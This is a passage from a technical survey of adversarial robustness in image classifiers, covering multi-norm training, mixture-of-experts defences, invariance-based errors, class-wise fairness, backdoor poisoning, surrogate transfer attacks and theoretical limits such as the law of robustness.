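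This is a sensible target because much of the shortfall in earlier experiments appeared only on new images. In ordinary ℓ∞ training, S2O lowered robust accuracy on the training images from 62.3% to 61.5% but raised it on test images from 52.8% to 55.1%. Adding S2O to RAMP raised union accuracy from 59.1% to 59.9% with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, and from 37.1% to 37.5% with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. Clean accuracy rose by 0.8 and 0.5 points, respectively. The gains over RAMP alone are about as small as the variation between runs, and Jin and colleagues don't report results for the combination at the standard budgets.

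### Sending inputs to different experts

If one set of weights can't match every specialist, a network could switch between several sets. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) does this with a mixture of experts, a network in which a small component called a router selects which of several alternative layers processes each input.

Training a full specialist for every attack would be expensive, so they get their experts from a curve. Earlier work, including ERMC, had found that a path of good networks often connects two separately trained ones. Let θ₁ be the weights of an ℓ1 specialist and θ₂ those of an ℓ∞ specialist. The curve is

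φ(t) = (1 − t)² θ₁ + 2t(1 − t) ω + t² θ₂,

where t runs from 0 to 1 and ω is a third set of weights that determines how the path bends. Training adjusts ω so that the networks along the path resist all three attacks. Those near either end are best against that end's attack, and those in between tend to be best against ℓ2 attacks.

Construction then takes three steps:

1. Score each point on the curve by its worst accuracy under the three attacks, and discard those more than two percentage points below the best.
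2. From the rest, pick the best network for clean images and the best for each attack.
3. Build one network that has four alternative versions of its three most sensitive layers, one from each of these experts, and shares all its other layers. Train the alternatives and the routers together.

Zhang and Wang compared the result with MSD and ERMC under AutoAttack. These percentages can't be compared with the earlier ones, because CIFAR-100 and a 100-class version of ImageNet are both harder than CIFAR-10 and the networks also differ.

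| Data and method | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, MSD | 54.7 | 17.6 | 33.2 | 24.9 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ERMC | 55.7 | 18.3 | 35.9 | 17.4 | 15.9 |
| CIFAR-100, Robust CurveMoE | 58.3 | 19.7 | 36.5 | 28.4 | 18.2 |
| ImageNet-100, MSD | 69.9 | 38.2 | 49.8 | 62.1 | 35.8 |
| ImageNet-100, ERMC | 67.2 | 40.5 | 50.7 | 42.2 | 37.5 |
| ImageNet-100, Robust CurveMoE | 73.6 | 42.0 | 54.3 | 67.6 | 39.7 |

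Robust CurveMoE scores highest in every column, including clean accuracy. This is more than a different compromise, because a waterbed effect would have put it behind in at least one. But it has more weights than the other models in the table, and Zhang and Wang don't compare it with specialists, E-AT or RAMP, so we can't tell how much of the gap it closes.

A router also gives attackers a new target. Zhang and Wang designed an ℓ∞ attack that pushes the router towards the ℓ1 expert and makes that expert fail. It reduced accuracy to 14.6% on CIFAR-100 and 38.2% on ImageNet-100. Both figures are below the union accuracies in the table, so AutoAttack had missed a weakness. If the attack used the standard ℓ∞ budget, the true union accuracy is no higher than these figures, which eliminates the lead over ERMC on CIFAR-100 and nearly eliminates it on ImageNet-100.

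Allowing more specialized experts made this worse. With a tolerance of ten points instead of two in the first step, the ImageNet-100 network scored 47.5% under the standard ℓ∞ attack but only 15.7% under the attack on its router. The routed network therefore still has a form of the problem it was meant to avoid, because an attacker gains more from sending inputs to the wrong expert when the experts are more specialized.

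### Attacks that were not part of training

Training against several attacks could protect a network against those three but weaken it against other changes to the image. Croce and Hein checked this with eight further attacks on CIFAR-10. Three change only part of the image (a few pixels, a patch or a surrounding frame). The other five apply the worst fog, snow, striped noise, elastic distortion or JPEG compression that the attacker can find. The table gives percentage accuracy for WideResNet-28-10. "Common corruptions" are ordinary ones, like those in the frequency experiments, that no attacker has chosen.

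| Training | Clean | Common corruptions | Fog attack | Elastic attack | Average of eight attacks | Union of eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 71.6 | 47.3 | 0.2 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ specialist | 81.9 | 72.6 | 36.0 | 59.4 | 30.5 | 2.0 |
| ℓ2 specialist | 87.8 | 79.2 | 44.9 | 56.6 | 29.6 | 4.5 |
| ℓ1 specialist | 83.5 | 75.0 | 35.6 | 53.3 | 34.9 | 8.6 |
| "Max" | 80.1 | 71.3 | 34.5 | 58.5 | 39.7 | 15.3 |
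| E-AT | 79.1 | 71.3 | 34.8 | 58.6 | 40.4 | 15.9 |

Training on several norms gave nearly twice the union accuracy of the best specialist on attacks that were not used to train any of these networks. A waterbed effect across these attacks as a group would have lowered union accuracy instead. Clean accuracy was a few points lower than the specialists'.

Fog is again the exception. Under the fog attack, E-AT scored 12.5 points lower than the ordinarily trained network. The networks trained on ℓ∞ or ℓ1 alone had already lost almost as much, so training on both norms added little. The loss also depends on the kind of training. Croce and Hein tested a network trained against any change that a model of human perception rates as small. It scored 53.5% under the fog attack, better than the ordinary network, but the comparison is only approximate because the two have different architectures.

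Robustness to small pixel changes seems to carry over to small local warps of an image, but not to rotations or shifts of the whole image. In the table, ℓ∞ training raised accuracy under elastic attack from 0.2% to 59.4%, and also training against the other norms hardly changed that. But Rowe and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained networks handled rotations and shifts worse than an undefended network did.

Jiang and Singh repeated the test with six unseen attacks. RAMP had a union accuracy of 26.1%, compared with 24.4% for "max" and 21.9% for E-AT. On common corruptions, RAMP scored 75.5%, about four points more than either. With the smaller ResNet-18, RAMP led "max" by five points on the unseen attacks but fell slightly behind on common corruptions.

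### Is the remaining gap a hard limit?

The strongest evidence for a limit is the similarity of the results on ResNet-18. Seven quite different training runs fell close to the same line when ℓ1 accuracy was plotted against ℓ∞ accuracy, and five years of new methods changed union accuracy by less than a point. If poor training alone caused the gap, some method should have produced results well off that line by now. The gap also grows with the ℓ∞ budget in a way that fits Tramèr and Boneh's theorem, in which the conflict depends on each attacker being able to do something the other cannot.

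But a bound of the kind they proved covers every possible classifier, and the larger network is already above the line. After conversion with RAMP, WideResNet-70-16 scores 54.7% under ℓ∞ attack and 57.9% under ℓ1 attack, a sum of 113 instead of 93 to 96. It beats the small network's ℓ∞ specialist by more than six points and comes within two points of the small network's ℓ1 specialist. The line must therefore depend on the network's size, its training data or both, and not only on the CIFAR-10 images.

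A more modest limit would apply to what a network of a given size can learn from a given set of images. Resisting ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks may require partly different features, and a network that has to learn both will have less capacity for each. Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Under AutoAttack, their five-network average scored 49.3% against ℓ∞ and 52.4% against ℓ1, while the best single network from the same curve scored 44.9% and 44.0%. Against ℓ∞, the average also beat a single specialist, which scored 46.0%, although an average of five specialists might have scored higher still.

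The 12-point gap in the large network fits either explanation, but it may be mostly the result of training for only three passes. A fair test would be to train networks of several sizes from scratch, against one attack and against all three, with the same data and the same amount of tuning. If the gap between the two kinds of training shrank steadily as the networks grew, capacity would be the likely cause. If it levelled off above zero, that would be the best experimental evidence so far that images themselves impose a trade-off between robustness to different attacks.

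## Costs found in other places: label-changing inputs, weaker classes and poisoned data

The training methods described so far all push a network to give the same answer throughout a region around each training image. If the region contains images that people would put in another class, a network that does this will misclassify them.

### Changes that alter the true class

In an ordinary adversarial example, the network's answer changes although a person would still give the original one. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) drew attention to the reverse case, invariance-based adversarial examples, in which a person would give a new answer but the network's stays the same. For example, changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5 that a network still classifies as a 3. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019)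 traced such errors to training against changes of limited size. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, then showed why a network can't always avoid both kinds of error.

In a simple example, a vertical line divides a sheet of paper. Everything to the left of the line is truly in class A, and everything to the right is in class B. An image of class A lies 1 cm to the left of the line, and the classifier must answer A everywhere inside a circle around that image.

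- If the radius is 0.8 cm, the whole circle lies in class A, so the classifier is right throughout it. But it may still wrongly answer B at a point 3 cm above the image, which is also in class A.
- If the radius is 3 cm, the classifier is right about that point, but a large slice of the circle now lies across the line. The classifier answers A there too, and is wrong.

No radius avoids both errors, because a circle extends equally in all directions, but the true boundary is closer in some than in others. The usual measure of robust accuracy doesn't detect the second error, because it compares every answer inside the circle with the original label.

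This gives an exact trade-off. Call an image exposed if some change within the budget moves it into another true class. Around an exposed image, a classifier can't both keep its answer fixed and always agree with people. If a share q of the test images is exposed, then

robust accuracy + true accuracy ≤ 2 − q,

where true accuracy is the share of images around which the classifier is always right by human judgement. If q is 0, both can be 100%. If q is 0.5, a classifier with 90% robust accuracy can have a true accuracy of at most 60%.

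### The MNIST experiment

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, where networks can resist fairly large changes. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for a similar training image of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then altered the digit to look more like that image, up to the maximum allowed change. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unmodified digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

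The program changed the human label of 21% of the digits with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and 37% with a budget of 0.4. Edits made by hand at 0.4 changed the label of 88%. All the labellers agreed on 98 of 100 unmodified digits, so careless labelling doesn't explain the new labels.

The next table shows how often three networks agreed with people on digits that the program had altered so that people labelled them differently. Binary-ABS is a defence that turns each pixel black or white and compares the image with a learned model of each digit.

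| Network | Robust accuracy at 0.3 (%) | Agreement with people, changes up to 0.3 (%) | Agreement with people, changes up to 0.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0 | 33 | 51 |
| Adversarial training at 0.3 | 92 | 0 | 16 |
| Binary-ABS | 77 | 0 | 8 |

Both defended networks did worse than the undefended one, so this is a loss in the everyday sense. The samples are small because most of the program's changes left the human label the same. But Tramèr and colleagues found the same ordering when the program could alter only a limited number of pixels, and in that test it changed the human label for 55% of the digits.

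They also tested a certified network, one with a mathematical proof of its robustness. The proof guarantees that for 87% of the test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can make the network abandon the original label. On the program's 100 images at that budget, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even for some images that people would label differently. If the hand-altered digits are typical, q is at least 0.88, and the inequality above limits this network's true accuracy to 25%.

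Part of the loss is an avoidable side effect of training. A network trained to resist changes of up to 0.2 did worse than the undefended network even on digits changed by 0.3 or more. Those digits lie outside the region the training covered, so a network could resist the smaller changes and still classify digits with these larger ones correctly.

Ordinary tests miss these errors because MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and few look like a 3 halfway to a 5. A network can therefore rely on a pattern that happens to match the label in the dataset and is very hard to erase. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial task. One feature is always +0.5 or −0.5 and determines the true class. Another is +1 or −1 and matches the class in, say, 95% of the collected examples. An attacker with a budget of 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first feature but not the second. A classifier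 that uses only the second feature has 95% robust accuracy, yet an attacker can make it wrong about the true class of every example.

### Where the true boundary lies

The conflict comes from the choice of threat model, and it disappears if the permitted region never crosses a true class boundary. Measuring the distance between images in a dataset, as Yang and colleagues did, can't show that the region never crosses one, because the measurement leaves out altered images that aren't in the dataset. On MNIST, a budget of 0.3 is within the radius that their theorem protects, but people relabelled a fifth of the digits that the program had changed by that much.

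At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, such crossings are rarer. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined the 2,629 attacked test images, out of 10,000, that a very robust network got wrong. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 tried to classify them. An image counted as valid only if at least two of the four chose the original class, or if one of the researchers did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these (about 280 images), at least two of the three researchers made the same mistake as the network.

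For about 3% of the test set, the standard budget seems to allow a change into another class, and robust accuracy counts the network's answer as an error although people give the same answer. These images are an exception to the earlier argument that people can still recognize an image after such an attack. The panel was very small and saw attacks on only one network. But leaving out all 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy only from 73.7% to 79.5%, so most of its errors have another cause.

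Larger budgets change the class people see far more often. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used an adversarially trained network to design changes to photographs of animals. With an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When the changes were designed to target a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. But this budget is ten times the one used to train the network, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training budgets change the class people see.

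One remedy is to replace the fixed radius with one that varies by input. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) proposes a region around each input that extends only as far as the class boundary. But the boundary is hard to locate. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as classification itself. With such a measure, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every image.

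Tramèr and colleagues reduced the loss of agreement with people by rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training, although networks trained at large perturbation budgets still agreed with people less often than the undefended one. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) added 500 label-changing digits, with new labels chosen by ten people, to the training data in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*.

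| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ attack at 0.3 | Label-changing digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| Adversarial | 96.2 | 88.9 | 57.9 |
| Adversarial, then label-changing digits | 99.0 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
| Both at once | 96.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |

Training on both at once recovered over half of the accuracy lost on label-changing digits, but lowered robustness to ordinary attacks by ten points. Each of the last two columns was measured on only 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little.

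### Uneven gains across classes

Average accuracy can also hide a loss that falls mainly on a few classes. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found that accuracy differed between classes whatever the dataset or type of network, and that adversarial training seemed to widen the differences. According to *GF-Score* (2026), this work showed that robust accuracy can vary by over 30 percentage points from class to class. This is partly because some classes, such as cats and dogs, share more features with other classes and are easier to confuse.

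The table gives the percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 reported in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025). Fair-ARD trains a network to imitate a robust one, giving more weight to the vulnerable classes.

| Training | Clean, average | Clean, weakest class | AutoAttack, average | AutoAttack, weakest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6 | 86.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
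| Adversarial training | 84.0 | 63.9 | 46.4 | 16.8 |
| TRADES | 81.5 | 67.6 | 48.2 | 25.9 |
| Fair-ARD | 83.8 | 69.4 | 48.0 | 25.1 |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 11 points on average and by 22 in the weakest class, compared with ordinary training. Under attack, the ordinarily trained network got nothing right, so adversarial training improved accuracy even in the weakest class, though by less than in other classes.

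The size of the gap depends on the method. Fair-ARD had almost the same average clean accuracy as adversarial training, and its weakest class scored 5.5 points higher on clean images and 8.3 points higher under attack. Helping the weakest class therefore doesn't have to lower average clean accuracy.

Many remedies give the weaker classes more weight during training, an approach that began with *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020). *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* found that adjusting the weights in this way lowered overall accuracy or robustness. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the class with the lowest robust accuracy on the training images may not be the lowest on new images, and that reweighting can increase this mismatch. The paper instead penalizes a measure of how heavily the network's errors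 concentrate in particular confusions between classes, and proves that this helps to limit the error of the worst class.

Other methods still raise accuracy on some classes partly at the expense of others. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports large gains in accuracy under attack for cats and deer, the weakest CIFAR-10 classes, and slight losses for some of the strongest.

In *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) instead gave each ImageNet image a second label that records how the training changed the image. The network therefore learns to separate the change from the object. The table gives the average error rate and its standard deviation across classes, both in per cent.

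| Training | Clean error | Spread across classes | Error under attack | Spread across classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.9 | 15.7 | 94.1 | 4.7 |
| Adversarial | 32.2 | 17.8 | 70.3 | 15.8 |
| Adversarial with extra labels | 26.7 | 16.8 | 32.7 | 15.3 |

On clean images, the extra labels removed about half of the increase in spread that adversarial training caused. The undefended network's spread under attack was small only because it failed on almost every class. The error of 32.7% under attack is surprisingly close to the clean error and was measured with only one gradient-based attack, so gradient masking may have made the network look more robust than it is. The improvement on clean images doesn't depend on that attack.

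### Poisoned training data

In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the network gives an answer the attacker chose whenever an image contains a particular mark, called the trigger, and behaves normally otherwise. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) tested whether adversarial training makes these attacks easier. They added a small patch to the corner of 5% of the training images, all from the class the attacker wanted the network to choose. The labels stayed correct, which makes the tampering hard to spot. They then measured how often the patch made the network choose that class for test images from other classes.

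| Dataset | Success of the trigger after ordinary training (%) | Success after adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1 | 99.9 |
| ImageNet | 3.9 | 65.4 |

The baseline is an undefended network trained on the same poisoned data, so this is a real loss. Even when the attacker poisoned only 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, the attack's success rate rose from 15.2% without the defence to 88.9% with it. With a certified defence on MNIST, it rose from 36.3% to 92.4%.

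Weng and colleagues attribute the result to the features that the networks use. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on faint patterns that an attacker could erase. A bright patch is hard to erase and appears only on images of the target class, so the network learns to rely on it. Maps of the pixels that most affected the networks' answers support this explanation. But a much subtler trigger, which only removed the blue from a small area, also worked better after adversarial training, so the explanation may be incomplete.

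Other experiments found the opposite effect. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), adversarial training cut a trigger's success rate from 100% under ordinary training to at most 5%. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared different triggers and threat models on CIFAR-10, which helps explain the disagreement. When the trigger was a faint picture blended into the whole image, ℓ∞ training at 4/255 reduced its success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%. A small patch still succeeded every time after ℓ∞ training at 12/255. At 16/255 its success rate fell to almost zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%.

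Training against small pixel movements worked much better against the patch, with 3.0% attack success and 84.2% clean accuracy. Gao and colleagues combined this with ℓ∞ training and tested seven backdoor attacks. Average attack success fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. But the ℓ∞ budget was only 2/255, so these figures don't show that one network can resist both backdoors and standard ℓ∞ attacks.

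Repairing a network after adversarial training may make it robust to both adversarial examples and backdoors. Weng and colleagues used neural cleansing, which reconstructs a likely trigger from the finished network and then trains the network to ignore it. On adversarially trained networks, this reduced the success rate of a patch trigger from 99.9% to 0% on CIFAR-10 and from 65.4% to 1.1% on ImageNet. With a more complex trigger on ImageNet, the success rate after the repair was 4.0% for the adversarially trained network and 39.8% for the ordinary one, although the two had faced different versions of the attack. A robust network's reliance on clear patterns makes it easier to backdoor, but it also seems to make the trigger easier to find.

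### Attacks on other networks

Robust networks may also make other systems easier to attack. Attackers who can't inspect a target network can design adversarial examples on a different network, called a surrogate, and try them on the target. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) tested whether adversarially trained networks make better surrogates.

They adversarially trained 36 types of ImageNet network at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and collected ordinarily trained versions of each. In the main experiment, they used both versions of four small types as surrogates and both versions of eight larger types as targets. They attacked 2,000 images with a budget of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy in per cent, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

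| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6 | 13.2 |

Replacing an ordinary surrogate with an adversarially trained one lowered the accuracy of ordinary targets by 6 points and that of adversarially trained targets by 35. The last column also shows a weakness in the adversarially trained targets, which did better than ordinary targets against ordinary surrogates but worse against adversarially trained ones. Their lower clean accuracy, mostly between 59% and 69%, may account for some of this, and the attack budget was eight times the one they had trained for.

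Awad and colleagues think that robust networks share a weakness because they learn similar features. In a picture of an ostrich, one robust network relied on the head, body and legs, while its ordinary counterpart relied more on feather texture and the background. An attack that disrupts the ostrich's shape is likely to fool any network that depends on it. A few example images are only modest evidence for this explanation, but the shared weakness appeared both within and between the two main families of image network.

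The harm to others may not keep growing as robustness increases. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) starts from the finding that networks trained against mild attacks make especially good surrogates. It argues that adversarial training makes a surrogate smoother, which helps attacks transfer, but also makes its gradients less like those of other networks, which hinders them. The budget of 2/255 in the 2025 experiment is mild, so a more robust surrogate might be less useful to an attacker.

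Awad and colleagues call for defences that avoid creating a shared weakness, but they don't offer one. The harm to other systems also depends on who has access to the robust network. Keeping its weights private prevents attackers from using it as a surrogate, but they can still train their own.

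## Whether more data and larger models reduce the cost

Most of the losses described so far come from networks of one size trained on one set of images. Losses forced by a fixed law would remain however many images or parameters a network had. If the losses shrink as datasets and networks grow, they are at least partly due to having too few images or parameters.

### Learning from too few examples

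Adversarial training adds altered images with correct labels, yet it makes networks less accurate on ordinary images. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed that this can happen even when a perfectly accurate and robust predictor exists. They attribute it to having too few examples: when a model has more coefficients than training examples, a few extra examples can make its predictions worse.

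A small example based on theirs shows how. Suppose each input has three features and the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃. An attacker may add 1 to each of the first two features and subtract 1 from the third, which leaves y unchanged. The learner sees one example, (0, 0, 1) with y = 1. Many linear rules fit it, and the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. In new inputs, the features vary independently around zero, with a variance of 1 for the first and 10 for the second.

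| Training | Coefficients | Average squared error | Change in answer under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With the altered example | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 2.75 | 0 |
| Robust self-training | 0.91, 0.09, 1 | 0.09 | 0 |

The altered example, (1, 1, 0) with y = 1, implies that the first two coefficients add up to 1, but not how to divide that total. The learner splits it evenly, so it gives weight to the second feature, which is irrelevant but varies a lot. The new rule resists the attack, but its clean error has nearly tripled.

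Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the extra examples cannot raise the clean error once there is enough data to determine every coefficient. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training narrowed as the number of training images grew.

Unlabelled data can also help, because they show which features vary most. Robust self-training, which other researchers proposed in 2019, first trains an ordinary model on the labelled examples. That model predicts labels for the unlabelled examples, and a second model is then trained adversarially on both sets. In the small case, this keeps the robust rule's answers on typical inputs as close as possible to the ordinary rule's, so most of the weight goes to the first feature. For linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the robust rule's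 clean error is never higher than the ordinary rule's, and that its error under attack is no higher than its clean error.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 |
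| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| TRADES, with unlabelled images | 89.7 | 63.1 |

The extra images raised both clean and robust accuracy. Compared with standard training on the same images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points without the extra images and by 4.6 points with them. The loss disappears in the theorem, but the theorem assumes a linear problem and unlimited data, and real images meet neither condition. The robust figures come from an attack of 20 gradient steps and are probably somewhat too high. For rotations and shifts, adversarial training caused no loss of clean accuracy even without the unlabelled images, and adding them raised clean accuracy from 95.0% to 95.8%.

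### No Free Robustness

How much data would be enough? Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove that on some tasks the amount is hopelessly large. For any number of training examples n, their "No Free Robustness" theorem gives a family of two-class tasks with three properties:

- Every task in the family has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
- A simple learning method finds a classifier with 100% clean accuracy on every task.
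- Every learning method has an average robust accuracy below 51% over the family.

For n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, each input has 22 large features, randomly set to +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. A secret table assigns a class to each of the 4.2 million possible combinations of large features, and every possible table defines one task in the family. The sign of the tiny feature always matches the class.

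The learner can easily classify clean inputs from the tiny feature alone, but an attacker can set that feature to zero. Robust classification therefore depends on the secret table, and 50,000 examples reveal at most 1.2% of it. For the other combinations, the learner can only guess, so its robust accuracy is at most about 50.6%. Someone who knew the whole table could classify every input correctly, even after any change smaller than 1, because such a change can't flip the sign of a large feature.

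A classifier can be perfect on both counts, and a learner would find it with enough data, so this is not a waterbed effect. About 16 million examples would bring robust accuracy to 99% here. But each additional large feature doubles that number, and with 100 features the table would have about 10³⁰ entries. Earlier work cited by Prach and Lampert found a much smaller difference for data that follow bell curves. For such data, robust learning needs more examples by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of features.

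Prach and Lampert also prove that an amount of data exponential in the input dimension is always enough. If inputs lie between 0 and 1 in each of d dimensions and some classifier resists ℓ∞ changes of size δ, then copying the label of the nearest training example gives 99% robust accuracy against changes half that size, using about 37 × (1/δ)^d examples. Yang and colleagues had shown that a robust and accurate classifier exists for well-separated classes, and this result gives a number of examples that is enough to find one by the nearest-example method. Prach and Lampert estimate that CIFAR-10 images behave as if they had about 28 dimensions, and that bringing the nearest training image within a distance of about 1 would take at least 10³¹ images.

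CIFAR-10 partly resembles the artificial tasks. Prach and Lampert split its images into 3,072 principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them, and trained networks on only some of these components. The robust networks have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which guarantees a minimum robust accuracy, here against ℓ2 changes of up to 36/255.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, clean test accuracy | Robust network, training images | Robust network, test images |
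|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 64 | 31 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 89 | 61 |
| 513–3072 | 2 | 85 | 9 | 9 |
| 1–16 and 513–3072 | 74 | 86 | 65 | 35 |
| All | 100 | 94 | 93 | 62 |

The components after the first 512 hold only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network can reach 85% accuracy with them alone. A robust network does no better than chance on them, because an attacker can overwrite signals this faint. The resemblance to the theorem is weaker than it first looks, though, because an ordinary network still reaches 91% without the faint components (second row), so they add only 3 points of clean accuracy to what the stronger components provide.

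On subsets of the CIFAR-10 training images, each doubling of the data raised guaranteed robust accuracy by about 5 points. More computation with the same data helped much less. The best network of this kind that Prach and Lampert report used a million extra images from a generative model and reached 78.1%. At 5 points per doubling, that much data should have raised their own result from 62% to about 84%. The gains may already be slowing, or generated images may help less than real ones.

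### The law of robustness

A shortage of parameters can also make a network fragile. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on how steep a function must be if it has few parameters and fits noisy data closely. With n examples in d dimensions and p parameters, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

√(nd/p),

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely it fits the noise. Fitting the data at all takes roughly n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd.

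The theorem needs three assumptions. The labels must contain noise that the inputs cannot predict, and the function must fit the training labels better than anyone could without fitting some of that noise. The parameters must not be astronomically large. And the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Formally, if f has Lipschitz constant L, the probability that f(x) differs from its average by t or more is at most

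2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property, as do bell-curve data. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions, although a mixture need not have the property itself.

The idea of the proof is to ask how likely one fixed function is to fit random labels of +1 and −1.

1. By isoperimetry, a function with a small Lipschitz constant can't be near +1 on a large share of inputs and near −1 on another large share. One of the two shares must be smaller than about exp(−d/L²).
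2. Both labels occur often among the n examples, so the chance that the function fits all of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. With N functions to choose from, the chance that any of them fits is at most N times as large. For this not to be tiny, the logarithm of N must be at least about nd/L².
4. A network with p parameters of limited size behaves like a collection of functions for which the logarithm of N is about p. So p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

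For data the size of CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the smallest possible Lipschitz constant is about 55 with 50,000 parameters, 5.5 with 5 million and 1 with 154 million. If typical inputs have length 1, a Lipschitz constant of 55 means that a change of length 0.04 could move the output from −1 to +1. Bubeck and Sellke give a construction that nearly reaches this minimum by placing a smooth bump of the right height at every training point.

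No such network of a fixed size can be smoother than the limit allows, but a designer can lower the limit by adding parameters. In Bode's theorem, by contrast, no linear controller can lower the total for a given plant when the loop has at least two more poles than zeros.

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments by Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. Assuming the digits have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, they estimate that the law requires 1 million to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet they estimate 10 to 100 billion, while the robust networks of the time had at most a billion. They rightly call this comparison "highly speculative", since the effective dimension is a guess, the law concerns ℓ2 distances while the experiments used ℓ∞ attacks, and a smooth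 fit to the training images doesn't guarantee robustness on new ones. The law also wouldn't apply if training stopped before the network fit the noise.

### Extensions of the law in 2026

The original version of the law, a conjecture about two-layer networks, put no limit on the size of the weights. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves it up to one logarithmic factor for piecewise-linear networks, including ReLU networks. The function such a network computes has a kink wherever two linear pieces meet. Kinks in different places can't cancel, so a function with a small Lipschitz constant can only have slight kinks, however large the network's weights are. The result doesn't extend to all deeper networks, because Bubeck and Sellke found three-layer networks with unlimited weights that break the law.

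Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, relaxes the law's assumptions about the data. The law still holds when inputs are less tightly concentrated, come from very different groups or depend on one another in sequence, and when the network has several outputs. Peter also works out the constants in the bound. For normally distributed data with 50,000 examples, 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 parameters, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is below 0.06, while the scaling formula without those constants gives about 55. Peter didn't try to optimize the constants, but at present the law describes how the limit scales and can't give a useful value for a particular network.

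The limit is even weaker without isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) covers any data within a bounded region, and its limit that doesn't depend on the number of parameters grows only like n^(1/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions. That factor is 1.004 for 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions.

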